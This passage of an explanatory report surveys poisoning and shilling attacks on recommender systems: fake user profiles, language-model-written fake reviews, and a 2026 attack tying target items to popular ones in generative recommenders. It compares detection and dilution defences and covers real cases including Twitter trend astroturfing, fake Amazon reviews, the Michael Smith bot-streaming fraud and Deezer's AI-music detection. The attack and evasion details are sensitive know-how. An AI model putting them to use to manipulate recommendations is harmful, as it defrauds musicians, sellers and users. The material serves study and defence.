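The rarest places had the largest relative gain but the smallest absolute one. Their reach grew from about 7 people to about 240, while the most popular places gained about 510 people. Tang and colleagues conclude that cold items are much harder to promote, and suggest this may be because their vectors lie farther from those of normal users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for every attack it compares and offers the same explanation.

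Tang and colleagues attacked six recommenders. In five of them, the most popular places gained more than the rarest ones, but in the sixth, a neural model, the rarest places gained 1.6 points and the most popular gained 0.8.

Wang, Lian and colleagues (2022) got very different results in *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense*. They added 3% fake users to three sets of film ratings and promoted either random films or unpopular ones with fewer than five ratings. All figures are for the top 50, and in every case the unpopular films had a reach of zero before the attack.

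| | FilmTrust | MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | MovieLens, 1 million ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 796 | 943 | 6,040 |
| False users | 24 | 28 | 181 |
| Reach of random films, average profiles | 16% before, 10% after | 2% before, 16% after | 0% before, 24% after |
| Reach of unpopular films, average profiles | under 1% | 17% | 86% |
| Reach of unpopular films, one type of learned profile | 43% | 30% | 87% |

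On the largest data set, films with very few ratings were far easier to promote than random ones. The main reason is probably that Wang and colleagues used a recommender that predicts star ratings, and false ratings shift a film's average more when it has few real ones. If all 181 false users give five stars to a film with four ratings of 3.0, its average becomes 4.96. A typical film in that data set has about 270 ratings, and if these average 3.0, the same attack raises the average only to 3.80. In the Gowalla data, a false user can only add a check-in, so there is no average to inflate.

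This does not explain why simple profiles failed on FilmTrust, where 24 false ratings would still raise a film with four ratings of 3.0 to an average of 4.71. The number of false users may matter more than their percentage. With the 25 imaginary ratings from the earlier example, the film would reach 4.72 on the large MovieLens set but only 3.91 on FilmTrust. The penalty on large values in matrix factorisation has a similar effect to the imaginary ratings, because it limits how far items with little data can rise.

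The recommender was also much more accurate on FilmTrust. It put a user's hidden film in the top 50 for 83% of users, compared with 20% on the smaller MovieLens set and 8% on the larger one. A film promoted by fake profiles therefore had to displace films that people actually chose. Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation, and three data sets are too few to separate them.

A few fake profiles can distort a rare item's ratings, but it is often hard to get the item recommended. Which effect matters more depends on whether the system ranks by stars or by behaviour, how much weight it gives to small numbers of ratings, and how many accounts the attacker has.

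### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks try to succeed with fewer accounts or more convincing ones. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generate fake users with a diffusion model, the kind of model that many image generators use. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, find an item that is easier to promote to the chosen users and pair it with the target item in fake profiles, so that the target benefits from the association.

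| Attack and data | False users | Target | Reach before | Reach after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues, MovieLens, top 50 | 1% (about 60) | unpopular | 0.02% | 0.30% |
| Qiao and colleagues, Douban, top 50 | 1% (about 28) | unpopular | 0.01% | 0.29% |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books, top 20 | 0.1% (10) | top 5% of items | 0.67% | 0.97% |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books, top 20 | 0.1% (10) | bottom half of items | 0% | 0.15% |

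The figures from Qiao and colleagues are for LightGCN, and those from Mao and colleagues are for matrix factorisation. On MovieLens, 0.30% is about 18 people, fewer than the 60 fake users needed to reach them. The same attack did better on some other recommenders, reaching 2.1% of Douban users on one of them. Qiao and colleagues report that popular targets on MovieLens reached about 10% of users, but they give no figure from before the attack, so the gain is unknown.

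With ten false accounts, Mao and colleagues raised the reach of popular books by 0.30 points and of rare ones by 0.15, again a smaller absolute gain for the rare items. Tang and colleagues' direct method failed to promote the rare books with that many accounts. In a test on similar users, the target item's reach was 1.14% when the attackers chose the item that was easiest to promote as the bridge, and 0.53% when they chose one that already ranked unusually high with those users.

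Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, had a language model write a review to go with each false rating. They added 3% false users to small sets of product and business reviews. In the set of 1,429 musical instrument buyers, where 3% is only 43 accounts, the target's reach in the top ten with a matrix factorisation model was 63%, compared with 26% for random profiles and 30% for bandwagon profiles. With LightGCN, the figures were 26%, 6% and 7%, which fits the view that hand-made profiles work poorly on newer models. All these figures show reach after the attack, not the increase it caused.

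*AlignPoison* (2026) applies the same idea to generative recommenders. It describes an attack that ties a target item to a popular one, so that the system recommends the target to people who have interacted with the popular item. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the platform's full popularity statistics. A public list of best-selling products or most-viewed videos is enough to choose the popular item.

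### Finding and diluting false users

Hand-made profiles are often easy to find because they resemble one another. When Tang and colleagues plotted users by their vectors, the random profiles formed a cluster. Learned profiles blended in with real users in one recommender's vectors but stood apart in another's, so a platform that checks several models has a better chance of catching them. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example of an older attack exposed by odd timing and too many repeats of the target item.

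Fake users can also look too normal. Qiao and colleagues measured how far each user was from the typical user. Real users averaged 1.63, with a variance of 0.35, while the fake users they created averaged 1.13, with a variance of 0.03. No fake user is suspicious alone, but the variance among real users is about twelve times as large, so a large batch of new, unusually average accounts could be a warning sign.

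Mao and colleagues tested two detectors and scored each with the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random false profile as more suspicious than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One of the detectors, an established method, scored 0.22 at most, which means it usually ranked false users as less suspicious than real ones. A platform that knew this could reverse the ranking and get at least 0.78. Mao and colleagues do not claim that their attack is undetectable.

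The other detector checked profiles for unusual pairs of items and scored 0.72 when every false user had both the bridge and the target. When only 30% of them had both, the attack was harder to detect and the score fell to 0.61, but the target's reach also fell by nearly half, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

When fake accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly real users. Suppose there are 10 fake accounts among 10,000 real ones, and the detector catches 8 of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the real users. It flags 108 accounts, and 100 of them belong to real people. Some of these people may be fans of an obscure band who all play the same few songs, which makes them look much like accounts created to promote the band. Deleting suspicious profiles could therefore harm niche listeners most, though this is an inference.

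Wang and colleagues dilute the false ratings instead of deleting them. They train three models side by side, and when two predict the same star rating for a film the user has not rated, they add that rating to the third model's training data. On the large MovieLens set, when average profiles attacked unpopular films, their method cut the films' reach from 86% to 3%. A standard defence, which trains the model to withstand small disturbances to its parameters, left it at 86%. Wang and colleagues' method also raised the share of users whose hidden film was in the top 50 from about 8% to 11%.

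The result is impressive, but the attackers had limited knowledge of the system, and none of them planned their attacks to get around the defence.

### Do correction methods help attackers?

Inverse weighting gives more weight to each interaction with a rare item, and that should include false ones. If an attacker adds 20 false plays to a song with 10 real ones, the false plays make up two thirds of the total, and the platform gives them as much weight as about 6,700 plays of a hit with 10,000 plays, rather than the 20 they would count as without the weighting.

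The effect is larger if the platform uses popularity counts from before the attack, because each false play then has a weight of 1/10 and the rare song's total weight rises from 1 to 3.

Re-ranking to reduce popularity bias also makes it easier for fake profiles to push an item to first place. In the earlier re-ranking example, Harbour led with a score of 0.80 and Quarry had 0.50. Suppose fake listeners add 20 plays to Quarry's 10. Without re-ranking, they must also raise Quarry's score above 0.80 to put it first. With the popularity penalty at α = 1, Quarry's strongest rival is Lantern, which scores 0.49 after the penalty, so Quarry needs a score of only 0.55 before the penalty.

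Correcting popularity bias can also weaken some attacks. PipAttack works faster by making a rare item look popular, which helps less if the system gives popular items no advantage. Bandwagon profiles may similarly become somewhat less effective if the system also reduces the influence of shared popular items when it compares users.

None of the attack experiments described above compared the same recommender with and without a popularity correction, so both effects are inferences from how the methods work. A simple direct test would add the same false users to both versions and compare the target's reach. It should also include a version with a cap on the weights, which limits how much any single interaction can count. The cap should reduce the attacker's advantage but leave some bias.

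### From small data sets to live platforms

One per cent of the users in the large MovieLens set is 60 accounts. On a platform with 100 million users it is a million, and even 0.05% is 50,000. Most of these attacks are impractical at that size if the number of false accounts required grows with the platform. But if a rare item needs only a fixed number of false fans to attract attention, the attacks need fewer accounts than these percentages imply. The experiments do not show which is true, because they vary the share of false users on small data sets and not the size of the platform.

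These tests also leave out the rarest items. Tang and colleagues dropped places with fewer than 15 check-ins, and Mao and colleagues dropped items with fewer than five interactions. On YouTube, an attacker could use 150 false views to lift a video past about two thirds of all others, but would gain almost nothing because nearly all viewing time goes to the top 1%. Reaching the top 50 is also far easier among 3,700 films than among 253 million songs.

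Attackers in the experiments usually have data that a platform would not give them. Qiao and colleagues assume that attackers have a quarter of all interactions, and Wang and colleagues found that attackers with 20% of the data often did about as well as those with all of it. Mao and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about large commercial platforms, which also check for bots, odd timing and networks of linked accounts, and where creating each account takes money or effort.

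Most of these experiments stop when the target item enters a recommendation list. On a live platform, real users would then respond to it. If they ignored it, the next round of training would push it back down unless the fake profiles stayed active. If they played it because it looked popular, as happened with most songs in *Leading the Herd Astray*, their plays would keep it in the list without the fake ones. An offline test on a fixed log cannot show which would happen.

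## Documented manipulation on platforms and what platforms did about it

Evidence of manipulation on live platforms comes from court records, company statements and outside measurements. A guilty plea establishes that a crime took place, but companies count only what their own detectors catch, and researchers can measure only what leaves a public trace. These sources cover only manipulation that someone noticed, so they don't show the total amount.

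### Buying a place at the top

An item just above the cutoff for a trending or bestseller list gets much more exposure than one just below it, so a few false interactions that lift an item past the cutoff can bring in many real ones.

Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) measured the manipulation of Twitter trends in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*. Groups of accounts, some of them hijacked from real people, posted the same keyword at almost the same moment and then deleted the tweets. Twitter's trend calculation counted the burst but ignored the deletions, so the keyword trended even though the tweets were gone. The researchers found more than 19,000 false trends, which made up at least 20% of the top ten global trends. The true share could be higher because their method detects only attacks with this pattern of deletion.

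*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in Facebook groups. Ratings and review counts rose during recruitment. A temporary change in Amazon's review policy let the researchers separate the effect of the fake reviews from that of other promotion, and they found a large effect on sales. When recruitment stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. Most of the sellers were therefore not using fake reviews to help good products get started.

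Musicians can also buy plays. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, companies that sell bot streams present them as a legitimate way for musicians to grow their brand. It is much less clear how often bought plays get a song recommended, because only the streaming service can see both the false plays and how they affected its recommendations.

### The Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, hid his false plays among tracks with few plays. He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to give up $8 million. On 6 October a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison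 sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls this the first US conviction for streaming fraud. Danish authorities had prosecuted a case earlier.

Most of the known detail comes from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). No jury tested its allegations. Prosecutors alleged, for example, that Smith took in more than $10 million, which is more than he agreed to give up.

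Smith allegedly bought email addresses in bulk and used them to open accounts under invented names, mostly on family plans because these cost less per person. In October 2017 he worked out his daily output in an email to himself. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts with 20 bots each, or 1,040 bots, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, they would earn about $1.2 million a year.

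Smith had too few songs for that many plays. In March 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers music to streaming services, warned him that one of his songs showed signs of abuse. That October it planned to withdraw all his releases after reports from several services. Smith denied everything, and wrote to two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams."

Under a February 2019 contract, an AI music company agreed to supply Smith with between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month in return for 15% of the streaming revenue or $2,000, whichever was greater. Smith gave the songs random titles and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball". By June 2019 he reported 88 million plays and about $110,000 a month, and asked for another 10,000 songs to spread the plays across more songs. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays since 2019.

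Prosecutors wrote that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would come to only a couple of plays per song. The correct figure for 50,000 songs is 20,000 plays each. A song with that many plays would still not attract attention, since Luminate counted 26.5 million tracks with between 1,000 and 100,000 streams in 2025.

Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* repeats a Justice Department example in which Smith's songs had 80.9 million streams on YouTube Music in April 2023, nearly nine times as many as Taylor Swift's catalogue. That would give Swift about 9 million, which seems low for a whole month, so the comparison may cover only some kinds of subscription.

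Smith's accounts were easier to spot than his songs. Playing 636 songs a day means starting a new one every 2 minutes 16 seconds around the clock. Someone playing three-minute songs nonstop would reach only 480. Smith could have made each account look human by playing fewer songs, but it would have earned much less. At half a cent per play, an account with 636 plays a day earns about $95 a month, while one with 20 plays a day earns $3, which leaves little or nothing after the subscription fee. Limiting how many plays per account earn royalties would therefore do more against this kind of fraud than searching for suspicious songs.

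### Who lost the money

Streaming services divide a share of their revenue according to plays, so any money earned by false plays comes out of everyone else's share. Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme had little effect on any artist, but prosecutors and industry groups disputed this.

Four billion plays over five years is about 800 million a year, or 0.016% of the 5.1 trillion streams that Luminate counted worldwide in 2025. At that rate, an artist who earned $1,000 a year would have lost roughly 16 cents, and somewhat more in earlier years, when total streaming was lower. No single musician would have noticed, but the losses added up to millions of dollars.

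The scheme probably had little effect on real listeners' recommendations, because bots that play only Smith's songs have no songs in common with real listeners. If the bots also played hits to look more human, they would have worked like bandwagon profiles. The court documents deal with royalties and do not settle this point.

### What Deezer counts

The French streaming service Deezer has used a detector for fully AI-generated music since January 2025. It looks for inaudible traces that music generators leave in the sound. The early figures in the table come from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* and from WIPO, and the later ones come from Deezer's announcements.

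| Date | AI tracks delivered per day | Share of all deliveries | Share of streams | Share of those streams judged fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | – | – |
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | – | – |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% | up to 3% | up to 85% (for 2025) |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | 85% (for 2025) |
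| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | up to 85% (for 2025) |

The 85% figure is for the worst month, not the whole year. Deezer (2026) said in January that it was "up to 85%", depending on the month, but later announcements sometimes leave out the "up to".

At least two thirds of the streaming fraud that Deezer detected in 2025 involved tracks it did not class as fully AI-generated. Deezer judged 8% of all streams that year fraudulent. Even if fully AI-generated tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for only 2.6 of the 8 percentage points.

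Deezer's fraud figures describe streams, not uploads, so they do not support chief executive Alexis Lanternier's claim that people upload most AI music to commit fraud. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that most of the AI tracks are never streamed. A track without plays earns a fraudster nothing, and its uploader may just have hoped for listeners.

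The counts also depend on the detector. Deezer reported 13.4 million AI tracks for 2025, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives more than 42 million for January 2025 to August 2026. Even at 90,000 a day, the first eight months of 2026 would add only about 22 million, which leaves about 7 million unexplained. These may be older tracks that Deezer found later, which would mean its 2025 count was too low. Deezer also sells the detector to other companies, so it benefits from showing that the problem is large and that its tool works.

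### Search terms with few results

Search engines also have a long tail, made up of terms that few people have written about. In *Data Voids* (2018), Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing and danah boyd of the research institute Data & Society gave that name to search terms for which little relevant or reliable material exists. One example was Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that hardly anyone had searched for before a mass shooting there in 2017. In the first hours after the shooting, people searching for news could find posts that tried to tie the gunman to left-wing activists.

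Manipulation is easier in a data void because few other pages match the search term. In the laboratory attacks, a rare item was hard to promote because it had to outrank nearly the whole catalogue. If only four pages match a search term, six planted pages are enough to take most of the first ten results, whereas six planted pages about a famous film would have to outrank millions. An attacker can also invent a phrase, fill the results for it, and then persuade people to search for it.

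In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false articles. A browser extension recorded the results they saw, and the effect was concentrated among those whose search engine returned lower-quality sources. Some had copied the article's own headline into the search box, which tends to find other pages that repeat the claim. The researchers did not plant any of the results, so the experiments measure the harm that poor results do, not how easily someone can create them.

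### Removal, labels and detection errors

Deezer removes every track it detects as fully AI-generated from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and it pays no royalties on streams it judges fraudulent. Removing AI tracks from recommendations keeps them from gaining real listeners, whose streams would divert royalties from other musicians. Smith's bots went straight to his songs without recommendations, so of the two measures, only withholding royalties would have stopped them.

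The removal applies to honest makers of AI music too. Even in the worst month of 2025, Deezer counted about 15% of these tracks' streams as genuine. Musicians who use AI for part of a song are mostly unaffected, because Deezer does not usually tag their tracks.

Deezer says its detection tool misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. In April 2026 about 95,000 of the tracks delivered each day were not fully AI-generated, so the tool would wrongly flag up to ten a day, or about 3,500 a year. Such a mistake would probably do less harm to a well-known band, whose fans search for it by name, than to a newcomer with few ways to reach listeners. Errors will do more harm once Deezer lets users hide AI tracks from their search results, which it has promised to do before the end of 2026.

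Labels are milder, since a labelled track stays available and listeners decide for themselves. Without labels, listeners have little to help them identify AI music. In a Deezer survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% could not tell two AI songs from a human-made one in a blind test. A year later, Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people did have some. The two figures come from different groups, so they are only roughly comparable. Deezer labels whole albums, so one AI track also causes a musician's other songs on the album to be labelled.

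### Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams

Since early 2024, a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn royalties for the recording. When it announced the rule, Spotify said that tracks below this threshold earned about three cents a month on average, and that distributors' minimum withdrawals and bank fees often kept this money from reaching the musicians. The money now goes to tracks that meet the threshold.

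At half a cent per play, a track below the threshold loses at most $5 a year. But the rule counts each track separately, so a musician with 20 songs that each get 900 plays loses up to $90, and would lose nothing if one song had all 18,000 plays. In Luminate's count, 88% of tracks had 1,000 streams or fewer on all services together, so hardly any of them could qualify on Spotify alone. The pool divides the money by plays, so hits receive most of it. If Spotify's plays are spread like those in Luminate's count, about two thirds of the money goes to tracks with at least a million streams.

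The threshold makes it pointless to upload millions of tracks that get a few false plays each, but it does little to stop someone like Smith. Suppose he had 200,000 songs and divided his 800 million plays a year evenly among them and across the four services named in the indictment. Each song would have had about 1,000 plays a year on each service, which is roughly the threshold. With 100,000 songs, each would have had about 2,000, or five to six a day, still too few to stand out.

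Spotify also began charging labels and distributors a fee for tracks with blatantly artificial streams. Distributors can pass the fee on to the musician or drop the musician. These penalties are fair for fraudsters, but they can also fall on musicians who paid for what looked like ordinary promotion without knowing the plays came from bots, or whose songs someone else targeted with bots.
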